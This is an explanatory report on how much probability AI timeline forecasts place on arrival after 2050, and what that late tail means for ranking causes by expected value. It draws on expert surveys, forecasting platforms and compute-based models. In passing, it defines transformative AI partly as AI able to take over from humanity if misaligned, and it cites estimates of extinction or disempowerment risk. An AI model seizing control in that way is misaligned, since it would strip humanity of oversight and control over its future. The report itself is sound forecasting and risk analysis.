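# The Long Right Tail of AI Timeline Forecasts and Its Weight in Cause Prioritization

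## What is the right tail of an AI timeline, and why does it matter for choosing causes?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when some advanced kind of artificial intelligence will arrive, given as a probability for each future year. Most published timelines put much of the probability in the next decade or two. The rest thins out slowly over the century and beyond, usually with a little left for the possibility that the event never happens. Statisticians call the thin late part of such a distribution the right tail, because time runs from left to right on a graph. For AI, 2050 is a convenient cutoff, so the right tail here means the probability of arrival after 2050 or never. This report calls that outcome "late arrival".

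The tail matters to anyone who spends money or effort on work that takes a long time to produce results. If a project should produce results in 2055, the world it affects will be very different depending on whether AI transforms society in 2030 or 2090. The project's value therefore depends on the tail of the forecast, which people seldom quote.

### Which arrival?

Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on a civilisational scale, is the event that matters most for long-range planning. The philosopher Toby Ord offers some markers in *Broad Timelines* (2026), written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. AI would count if it could take over from humanity were it misaligned (had aims its makers did not intend), if it had made half of all people permanently unemployable, or if it had doubled the global rate of technological progress.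 Ord chose this threshold because plans that mature after it are likely to be seriously disrupted. Other writers set the bar higher. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the think tank RAND, traces the term to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 required a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Modellers often translate that into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, which could come years after a doubling in the rate of technological progress.

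Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or beats skilled humans at most cognitive work. This definition concerns what the AI can do, so AI could meet it before the world had changed much. The threshold is also blurry. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, where hikers cannot say at which step they entered it but later agree that they are above it. This blurriness matters little for the right tail, because a year or two of doubt about when AI crosses the threshold barely changes the chance that it does so after 2050, whereas forecasting a different event can change the chance a great deal.

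In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked AI researchers when they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. By their definition, HLMI arrives once machines working without human help can do every task to a higher standard than people and at a lower cost. Full automation of labour arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. The two sound nearly identical, yet the combined forecasts reached even odds in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for full automation. Grace and colleagues told respondents in both cases to think about feasibility and ignore adoption, although Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, a difference that would explain part of the gap. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes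 the gap but suspect that the phrasing accounts for part of it.

The same label can also cover different events. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an earlier poll that defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine able to do most human professions as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of arriving by some time around 2040 to 2050. This milestone is easier than the one behind the 2047 figure, so the similar dates don't show agreement.

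Forecasters who expect change soon tend to use finer milestones. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep its automated researchers than the best human team in the world. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", which beats the best human experts at virtually all tasks, would arrive before 2028. They had moved their dates earlier mainly because the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. Their forecast for the AI researcher assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. This assumption makes the right tail thinner, because a long pause is one way AI could arrive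 late.

Society may take time to change after a capable machine is built. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it spreads into widely used products and when it measurably affects work, security or politics. American factories took two to four decades after electricity was first adopted to show productivity gains across the sector. AI may move much faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months and a sufficiently capable system could help with its own deployment. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right. The same person could make a forecast of AGI with almost no right tail and a forecast of transformation with a thick one.

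In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) lists several things a timeline might forecast, including a point of no return after which human decisions can no longer change the course of events. That point may come before any visible transformation, and it could be the date that matters for somebody deciding where to put money.

### Reading a timeline

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster divides up the probability of transformative AI as follows. The numbers are invented.

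| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of no arrival by its end, S(t) |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 12% | 88% |
| 2029–2030 | 20% | 68% |
| 2031–2033 | 18% | 50% |
| 2034–2040 | 18% | 32% |
| 2041–2050 | 12% | 20% |
| 2051–2100 | 12% | 8% |
| After 2100, or never | 8% | |

The mode of a distribution is its most likely time. Here that is 2029–2030, at 10% a year, though the forecaster still thinks those years will more likely than not pass without transformative AI. The median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not, is the end of 2033. If the chance within each row is spread evenly, the 10th percentile, the date by which there is a 10% chance of arrival, falls in 2028, and the 90th falls in 2092. The 64 years between them are the 80% interval, which has an 80% chance of containing the true date.

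The right-hand column is the survival probability, S(t), the probability that transformative AI has not arrived by the end of year t. If F(t) is the probability that it has arrived by then, S(t) = 1 − F(t). The function comes from the study of lifetimes. *Reliability or survival function*, a page in NIST's engineering handbook, defines it as the probability that a unit survives beyond time t. In a timeline, the arrival of AI takes the place of the unit's failure. Every machine part eventually fails, but AI might never arrive, so S(t) levels off at the probability of "never" instead of falling to zero.

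The size of the right tail is S(2050), the chance of late arrival. In the table it is 20%, even though the median is 2033. A reader can infer very little about the tail from the median. Half the probability must lie after 2033, but that half could all fall before 2050 or all after it, so S(2050) could be anything from zero to 50%.

The tail also becomes more probable as years pass without transformative AI. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2033 and the forecaster has learned nothing else, the chance of late arrival becomes S(2050) divided by S(2033), or 40%.

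Real forecasts can look much like the invented one. Earlier in 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario and a leading proponent of early timelines, published a distribution for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to Ord's Forethought essay, the mode was 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050, so there was at least a 10% chance of arrival after 2050. Ord also divided the distribution by American presidential terms: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. The 24% is the survival probability for January 2037. Kokotajlo has since moved to earlier dates, as one of the forecasters behind the November update, so these figures illustrate the shape of such forecasts better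 than they reflect his current view.

A single year conveys little of this. Ord warns that an audience that hears "four years" will take it to mean between three and five. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, AI Impacts, the research project behind the 2023 survey, recommends quoting two points on the distribution, such as a 20% chance of full automation becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

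### Why the late side is longer

A distribution with a longer tail on the right has right skew. *Skewness* (von Hippel, 2010) explains that this is common for quantities that have a floor and no ceiling, and durations are a standard example. A component cannot fail before it starts running, but it may last for decades. The wait for AI also has a floor and no ceiling. If the median forecast is 2033, then as of the end of 2026, AI can arrive at most seven years earlier than the median but can arrive seventy years later.

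A floor does not guarantee skew, but errors in judging the pace of technological progress add to it. Forecasters are often unsure of that pace by some factor, such as two. If the work could go twice as fast as expected or half as fast, a seven-year wait could become three and a half years or fourteen, so errors of the same proportion in speed produce unequal errors in years. Mowshowitz makes a related point about exponential growth, where small differences in acceleration become large differences in dates.

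Measuring the skew of a timeline takes some care. The usual statistic averages the cubed distance from the mean, and a timeline with any probability on "never" has no finite mean arrival date. von Hippel describes an older measure, due to A. L. Bowley, that needs only the median m and the quartiles q₁ and q₃ (the 25th and 75th percentiles):

(q₁ + q₃ − 2m) / (q₃ − q₁)

Bowley's measure is zero for a symmetric distribution and cannot exceed 1. In the invented forecast, the lower quartile is about four years before the median and the upper quartile about thirteen years after it, so the skew is roughly 0.55. But the measure ignores everything beyond the upper quartile, so moving the last 20% of the probability from the 2050s to the 2150s would not change it. S(2050) and S(2100) are more useful for measuring late arrival.

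### From dates to causes

Cause prioritization means comparing whole areas of work, such as malaria control, pandemic preparedness, farm animal welfare or AI safety, by how much good an extra unit of money or labour would do in each. Because outcomes are uncertain, the comparison uses expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A grant with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives, so it ranks above a grant that is certain to save 80.

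Those probabilities have to account for the state of the world as well as whether the project succeeds. Take a research programme that should deliver a treatment for a slowly progressing brain disease in 2055. The scientists could do equally good work whenever transformative AI arrives, but the value of that work would still depend on the timing and outcome of AI. If transformative AI arrives in 2032 and goes well, AI systems may find a treatment by 2036, and the programme will have added little. If it arrives in 2032 and ends in catastrophe, there may be no patients left to treat. If it arrives in 2080, patients get 25 years of benefit that they would otherwise have missed.

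Some slow projects keep their value even when AI comes early. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider a century's worth of change within a decade, and ask which problems people could leave for a well-aligned superintelligence to solve. The brain disease looks like a good candidate. They also discuss windows of opportunity that close early, and challenges such as the concentration of power and the governance of space, where arrangements made beforehand might shape what follows. The value of work on these challenges depends on whether it is ready in time.

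The simplest rule for the treatment programme is to count its benefit only if transformative AI has not arrived by 2055. The programme then keeps a fraction S(2055) of its face value, which is just under 19% in the invented forecast. If a second forecaster also has a median of 2033 but is certain that transformative AI will arrive by 2045, the same rule gives the programme no value. Two funders with the same median could therefore disagree completely about the grant.

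The right tail can matter even to people who expect AI to arrive early. Mowshowitz, who puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at not far under 50%, says that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or has no fallback in case things take longer.

Whether the tail should change anyone's choice of cause depends first on its size, which varies with the event being forecast, the people asked and the month they answered. It also depends on whether the forecasts are credible, since a respondent who writes down 2150 may have a reason for that date or may have no idea. Finally, it depends on how much of a cause's expected value comes from worlds where AI arrives late. That is determined by both the probability of those worlds and leverage, the difference that one more unit of work makes if AI arrives at a given date. A 20% chance of late arrival could account for most of the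 expected value of some causes and very little of the expected value of others.

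## How much probability do expert surveys put on arrival after 2050?

Expert surveys put between perhaps 5% and about 80% on arrival after 2050, depending on the question and on who answers it. In 2023, AI researchers put slightly under 50% on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arriving after 2050, and about 80% on full automation of labour arriving after that year. In spring 2026, a panel of AI experts put about 60% on AGI arriving after 2050. A group of AI safety leaders who answered a similar question in February 2026 expected AI much sooner. The published results mostly give the years by which respondents saw a given chance of arrival, so the chance of arrival after 2050 has to be estimated from those years.

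### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI since 2016 among researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023, when the organisers expanded from two conferences to six venues. The questions barely changed, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so any shift in the forecast dates should come from changes in opinion or in who answered.

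In the first survey round, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reported 2059 for the second round, later revised to 2060. In the 2023 round, the date moved up to 2047. The date for full automation moved from 2164 in the 2022 round to 2116 in the 2023 round.

Grace and colleagues also give the years in which the 2023 forecasts reach 10%, which help to estimate the tail. For HLMI, the chance rises from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, or two percentage points a year. If it rises no faster after that, it gains at most six more points by 2050, leaving 44% to 50% for later years. For full automation, the chance is 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116. A straight line between those points gives 17% by 2050. The real curve probably climbs faster at first, so about 80% is a fair estimate of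 the chance that full automation arrives after 2050.

The late part of these curves involves more guesswork than the early part. Each respondent gave only three points, either the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arrival or the chances of arrival within three set periods. The analysts then fitted a full curve to each person's points and combined the curves. If a researcher gave chances only for the next few decades, their curve beyond that comes entirely from the fitted formula.

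In 2024, AI Impacts reanalyzed the survey, handling the answers differently, and got a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The chance of arrival after 2050 is still a little under 80%, but the chance of arrival after about 2100 drops from more than 50% to about 20%. The survey is therefore much better evidence about 2050 than about 2100.

The HLMI figure is also conditional, because AI Impacts told respondents to assume that human scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption". This rules out a world war or a similar catastrophe that sets research back by decades, so a planner has to add those cases back in. If there is a 10% chance of a disruption severe enough to prevent HLMI before 2050, and a 47% chance of late arrival otherwise, the total chance of late arrival is 0.9 × 47% + 10%, or about 52%.

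### Why full automation comes so much later than HLMI

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation could take another 69 years to automate. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) asked whether researchers really expect AI to surpass people at everything, including AI research, and the world to then carry on much as before for several generations. Few people would defend that forecast if asked directly. The gap more likely comes from how people answered the two questions, and Grace and colleagues offer several possible reasons.

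The condition about disruption, which applied only to HLMI, can't explain much of the gap. Respondents might have answered the full-automation question with wars and collapses in mind. But for this to lower the chance of arrival by 2050 from about 53% to about 20%, they would have to put the chance of a disruption severe enough to prevent arrival at roughly 60%.

The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Before being asked about full automation, respondents estimated when machines could take over particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. Someone who has just thought about a surgeon's work may find it harder to imagine machines doing everything. The phrase "every task" is more abstract and brings fewer obstacles to mind.

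People may also think of tasks as mental work and of occupations as including physical work, so robotics could push the second date back. One of the AI safety leaders provided a little evidence on the size of this effect, estimating that leaving out physical jobs would bring their dates forward by one to three years. Researchers who are more doubtful about robots might expect a much larger delay, but robotics probably doesn't explain the whole 69-year gap.

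Finally, respondents may have ignored the instruction to think about feasibility and imagined employers replacing their staff. The mistake is easy to make, since even Sarma and colleagues count deployment as part of full automation. If respondents did so too, their dates are poor forecasts of AI's capabilities but may be better forecasts of when it will transform the economy, which matters more to someone funding work whose benefits come in 2055.

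Nobody has separated these effects, so there is no good reason to treat either date as the researchers' real opinion. Headlines usually use the HLMI date. AI Impacts itself wrote in 2022 that its headline HLMI forecast "biasedly" left out the answers on full automation, which were much later in the 2016 survey. Weighting the two questions equally would put the chance of arrival after 2050 at a little under two-thirds.

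### The December 2024 round

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so researchers' predicted dates had probably moved earlier again since 2023.

One forecast from that round has already proved too late. The median researcher did not expect AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind until about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026). The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar reward. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. The typical respondent had therefore given at least even odds of arrival after 2050 to something that happened in less than two years.

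This is a serious reason to doubt the long tails in these surveys, though more so for some milestones than others. AI has improved unusually fast at mathematics, where a computer can check an answer and no robot is needed, whereas HLMI requires machines to be better than humans at every task. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The researchers' dates for intellectual achievements look much too late, but the evidence against late dates for economic transformation is weaker.

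### The LEAP panel

Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who have proven records on short-run questions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

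For this question, AGI meant a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile human professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running it could cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it did.

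The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The overall chance of AGI by each of these years is therefore the stated probability multiplied by 80%. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and the superforecasters' median arrival year was 2047, under the same assumption.

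| By the end of | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance | Chance of no AGI yet, S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% | 80% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% | 40% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% | 20% |

The experts left about 60% for arrival after 2050, with 40% for the second half of the century and 20% for later or never. The overall forecast reaches 50% in about 2057, so "median 2050" does not mean that half the probability comes before then. On these figures, a project expected to produce results in 2055, such as a research programme on a brain disease, has a better than even chance of doing so before AGI.

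The multiplication is only approximate, because the panelist who gives the median answer to one question may not give the median answer to the other. Suppose three panelists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 40%, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, at 20%, 90% and 50%, respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each panelist's own two answers gives 19%, 72% and 20%, with a median of 20%. The real panel is much larger and the error is probably smaller, but the 60% could still be off by several points in either direction.

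The wording also makes the forecast date later, since a majority of the panel might take a while to agree that AGI had arrived. Readers have already had trouble with LEAP questions about what panelists will say. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) gave the average expert's chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 as 23%. A commenter objected that this misreported the result, because panelists had estimated what share of their colleagues would choose that description.

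Another question in Wave 8 comes closer to transformative AI. The institute asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, the statistician Nate Silver's ranking of technologies. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10. If transformative AI starts at about level 9, they gave it a 35% chance of arriving by 2040.

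The 35% is well above the roughly 20% chance that experts gave to AGI by the end of 2039. Part of the difference may be statistical, since the 35% is an average, which a minority of very high answers can raise, while the AGI figures are medians. But experts may also think that AI could change the world as much as agriculture did before it outperforms good professionals in every office job. In that case, the 60% for AGI after 2050 overstates the chance they give to transformative AI arriving that late.

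### AI safety leaders

In February 2026, organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed people due to attend. The summit is a small meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk, which covers risks that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The published results cover 59 respondents. The organisers defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. They borrowed much of AI Impacts' wording on full automation, including the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

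The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. Half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and the latest was 2045, so no respondent gave more than a 50% chance to arrival after 2045. Among the 48 people who gave a date for a 25% chance, the median was 2030.

It is harder to tell how much probability these respondents put on the years after 2050, because the survey had no question about the late side of their forecasts. A crude extrapolation gives about 5%. The chance that AGI had not arrived fell from 75% in 2030 to 50% in 2033, a drop of one third in three years, and continuing at that rate would leave about 5% at the end of 2050. But forecasters often assume a slower decline in later years, reasoning that if AI has not arrived by then, it is probably harder to build than they thought. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast from earlier in 2026 had a median of 2030, three years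 before this group's, and still left at least 10% after 2050. A similar or somewhat larger probability would be unsurprising for this group.

The range from 2027 to 2045 can also mislead. It shows how much the respondents' medians differ, but respondents can have similar medians while each is very unsure of the date.

### Who answers, and how much that matters

The safety leaders' 2033 and the AI researchers' 2116 come from nearly the same wording, but the leaders had an easier milestone, only 90% of roles, and had seen two more years of progress. The LEAP experts are a better comparison because they answered within about three months of the safety leaders. Their definition excluded physical work, which should have made the date earlier, yet their overall forecast reached even odds about 24 years later than the safety leaders' did. Some of this gap is explained by the definition's requirement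 that every non-physical occupation be included and that the panel agree, but much of it probably comes from who was in each group.

People who expect AI in 2090 have little reason to build a career around its dangers, so they seldom become AI safety leaders. Those who worry about the harms of present systems often call themselves AI ethicists and attend different meetings. The safety leaders' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which asked a different group a different question, the median researcher gave about 5% to outcomes as bad as extinction from advanced AI.

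AI Impacts tries to reach a much broader group, but most of the people it contacts don't reply. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) pointed to the 15% response rate and suspected that researchers unconcerned about AI risk had ignored the invitation. If such people also expect slower progress, the survey understates the tail. Grace and colleagues compared the groups they could identify and found that most responded at similar rates. AI Impacts' *FAQ* also defends the survey by comparing respondents with non-respondents. These checks can reveal whether, say, senior researchers are missing, but they are less useful for detecting a shortage of people with a particular view of the future, since nobody knows the views of those who didn't answer.

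Some critics object to asking researchers for dates at all. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in summer 2024 about their attitudes instead of their predictions. They argue that the AI Impacts survey treats its respondents as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that forecasting surveys hide the uncertainty and diversity of scientific opinion. Only 3% of their respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. Their response rate was 7.6%, so AI Impacts is not alone in having a low one.

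This criticism is fair when somebody quotes "2047" as what researchers believe, but it is less convincing against the full results, which show the disagreement. In the 2023 survey, the middle half of respondents' own median dates for full automation of tasks or occupations ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. A combined forecast can therefore have a thick tail because a few people expect AI very late, because many people are each unsure, or both.

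O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This doesn't necessarily imply a large right tail, because a researcher who thinks AGI needs a new idea may expect someone to have that idea within ten years.

Expectations also vary with where people work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, in which academics were more sceptical of explosive progress than staff at the frontier AI companies. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, October 2026) reports that 91% of staff at Anthropic expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with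 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, thought that AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

It is hard to know how far to discount insiders' forecasts, because insiders work with the strongest models every day but also chose to join an AI company and may profit from its success. O'Donovan and colleagues recommend scepticism towards people with a financial or political stake in a technology. Over the past 18 months, though, following that advice too strictly would have worked badly. Todd found that AI experts had underestimated the pace of progress, and that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic, since things they expected in six months generally took six to eighteen. This record supports taking insiders seriously about the next few years, but it provides very little evidence about 2060, because neither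 group has been tested on a date that distant.

These timeline surveys also all came before the sharp revisions of autumn 2026, when Lifland and colleagues brought their forecast of a superhuman AI researcher forward to 2027. The same news would probably thin the LEAP experts' tail too, but perhaps not by much. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both Wave 1, in summer 2025, and Wave 8, nine months later, the experts' average expectation of AI's impact by 2040 rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 on the ten-level Richter scale.

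## How much do forecasting platforms and timeline models put after 2050, and what produces that tail?

In autumn 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a website where members of the public predict future events, probably gave AGI about a 10% chance of arriving after 2050. People who publish their own timelines vary more. Daniel Kokotajlo put the figure at 6% at the end of 2025, while Toby Ord's March 2026 forecast implies about 30%. These figures are all well below the LEAP experts' 60%. Most are estimates based on published medians and quartiles.

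### Metaculus and Manifold

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) is the forecasting question closest to AGI. To count, a single AI system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges use text, images and audio to try to expose it as an AI. It must average at least 90% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, with no subject below 75%, and solve at least 90% of problems in APPS, a coding benchmark, on the first attempt. It also needs general robotic skills. Someone must announce the system publicly, so one that a company keeps secret doesn't count.

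The robotics requirement probably makes the date later, but the criteria don't require AI to have changed the world. On a related Metaculus question with only 35 forecasters, the median forecast was 7.4% annual growth in world GDP five years after AGI. The forecast gave a one in four chance of growth below 3.4%, which is close to the recent rate. A system could therefore meet the criteria years before AI becomes transformative, so the chance that transformative AI arrives late should be somewhat higher than the figures in this table.

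| Date of forecast | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by | Rough chance after 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 | 13% |
| October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 | 20% |
| June 2026 | March 2029 | February 2033 | June 2041 | 15% |
| July–October 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 | 10% |

The last column is an estimate. In the most recent row, the chance that AGI has not arrived falls from 50% to 25% in about six years, reaching 25% in October 2036. If it keeps halving every six years, about 5% is left at the end of 2050. But the decline may slow. The median is about four years after the forecast date and the upper quartile about ten, roughly two and a half times as far. If the next halving is again two and a half times as far from the forecast date, it comes around the end of 2050 and leaves about 12%.

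In February 2025, Metaculus also displayed a 1.7% chance of arrival after 2199, which helps to choose between 5% and 12%. If the remaining probability had halved at a steady pace from that month's quartiles, practically nothing would have been left by then, whereas a slowing decline would have left nearly 4%. The slowing decline fits much better, so the table's estimates lean towards it.

The 1.7% is weak evidence about the distant future because forecasters gave nearly the same chance for an easier milestone. In July 2025, they gave a 1.5% chance of arrival after 2200 on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). The median forecast for that milestone was 2027. Forecasters who had thought carefully about the far future should have given the harder milestone a clearly larger chance of never arriving, unless they were mostly thinking of a catastrophe that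 would end all AI development.

The tail grew during 2025 and then shrank by about half. Between October 2025 and June 2026, the median on Metaculus moved only four months earlier, but the upper quartile moved four years earlier. The October figures appeared beside the easier question (Anthony, 2020). By mid-November 2026, the median had moved again, to 15 April 2030, which probably puts the chance of late arrival slightly below 10%.

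Manifold, where people bet with play money, has a copy of the question, titled *When will the first general AI system be devised*. In April 2026 its expected date was 2036, on a scale that ended in 2100. An expected date is an average, so you can't infer much about the tail from it. An average of 2036 could come from a 90% chance of arrival around 2032 and a 10% chance around 2075, or from complete certainty about 2036. The market also had very few traders.

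### How a compute-based model produces a tail

Many timeline models estimate how much more effective compute developers need and how quickly they will get it. Effective compute is the computing power used to train an AI system, multiplied by the gains from better software. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combines investment, hardware prices, algorithmic progress and an uncertain compute requirement to give a probability of transformative AI for each year. *GATE* (2025), also from Epoch AI, adds a feedback loop in which AI automates work, the economy grows and investors put more money into AI.

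In a hypothetical example, developers increase effective compute fivefold each year (0.7 powers of ten) for six years from the end of 2026. Growth then drops to about 40% a year (0.15 powers of ten).

| Extra effective compute needed | Gap in powers of ten | Gap closes in | Gap closes if growth never slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 3 | 2031 | 2031 |
| 10,000 times | 4 | 2032 | 2032 |
| 100,000 times | 5 | 2038 | 2034 |
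| 100 million times | 8 | 2058 | 2038 |

By the end of 2050, developers have gained 4.2 powers of ten in the six fast years and 2.7 in the next eighteen, for a total of 6.9. The chance of arrival after 2050 is therefore the chance that the gap is larger than 6.9. If a modeller considers every gap from 1 to 9 equally likely, that chance is about 26%, and the median arrival date is 2038.

This tail requires both a wide range of gaps and the slowdown in growth. If growth never slowed, even a gap of 9 would close before the end of 2039, and there would be no chance of late arrival. A modeller who was sure that the gap was smaller than 4 would expect AI before the slowdown began.

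There are good reasons to expect growth to slow. A budget of $100 billion that tripled every year would pass $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, in under seven years. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) also lists limits on chip production, energy and recruitment.

The best-known early model of this kind was Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report from 2020. Cotra based the compute requirement on what it would take to train the human brain. The median date for AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution was 2050, which left half the probability for later or never. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model added the effect of AI helping with AI research, and originally gave a date of 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, and with updated inputs the model gives medians in the late 2020s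 or early 2030s.

AI's help with research can close gaps that spending alone would leave open. METR has a fairly simple model of how this works. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), software efficiency, E, grows at a proportional rate of

(L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × E^(−β)

Here L is human research labour, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. When AI does half the tasks, people concentrate on the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. When AI does 99%, each gets a hundred times as much. The exponents α and ζ represent diminishing returns to labour and compute. If α is 0.2, which is within METR's range, a hundredfold increase in labour makes research only about 2.5 times as fast. The last term reflects the increasing difficulty of finding further gains.

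In METR's model, the share of tasks AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. METR's assumptions imply that going from automating half of AI research to automating 99% of it requires effective compute to grow by 3 to 8.4 orders of magnitude. This is close to the range in the invented example, yet METR's median date for 99% automation is 2032. Thomas Kwa, who built the model, thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or is deliberately slowed.

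The difference comes mostly from software. In METR's model, effective compute initially grows about thirteenfold a year, 2.6-fold from extra compute times fivefold from better software. Compute growth slows after 2029, falling to 1.25-fold a year by 2058, but research keeps improving the software. In the invented example, software progress nearly stops when spending levels off. This resembles the wall Kwa describes, in which growth in compute and labour slows around 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and companies run out of new ways to spend money on performance. In a model like this, much of the probability of late arrival comes from the possibility of such a wall.

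Kwa gave every uncertain assumption in METR's model a fixed minimum and maximum, so the result doesn't show that late arrival is nearly impossible. If the true gap is 12 powers of ten, no run of the model will include it. Kwa also spent only about 15 hours on the work and described the inputs as "basically educated guesses".

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model is more detailed, with 33 parameters to METR's eight. Its first main milestone is the automated coder, which arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The later milestones are the superhuman AI researcher, then AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, then superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans at those tasks.

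The inputs include the leading company's computing power, the size of its human workforce and how fast AI takes over its coding. The model also includes "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Forecasters choose a range for each parameter, and a computer runs many simulations with values drawn from those ranges. The model's right tail for a milestone is the share of simulations that haven't reached it by the end of 2050.

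The original version used METR's time horizon to estimate how far off an automated coder was. The time horizon is the length of coding task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. The model's results depend heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the one before. According to METR, changing that single parameter could move the automated coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049.

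At the end of December 2025, Eli Lifland's median for the automated coder was mid-2032, with a 10% chance of arrival after 2085. A curve through those two points puts roughly 20% of the probability after 2050. Lifland's simulations alone had a 10% chance of arrival after 2062, which implies about 14% after 2050. The rest, nearly a third of the tail, came from adjustments Lifland made mainly because the model might contain mistakes and AI companies might run short of training data.

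Kokotajlo also allowed for a delay of decades, but suggested only a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. Ord later read a chance of at least 10% from Kokotajlo's published chart. The figures may differ because the 6% was a rough estimate for a loosely defined AGI, while the chart used a more precise milestone.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* warns that the longer a simulation runs, the more likely reality is to diverge from it dramatically. Some of its simulations run into the 2050s and beyond, but the forecasters say they would never confidently extrapolate the time-horizon trend for thirty years.

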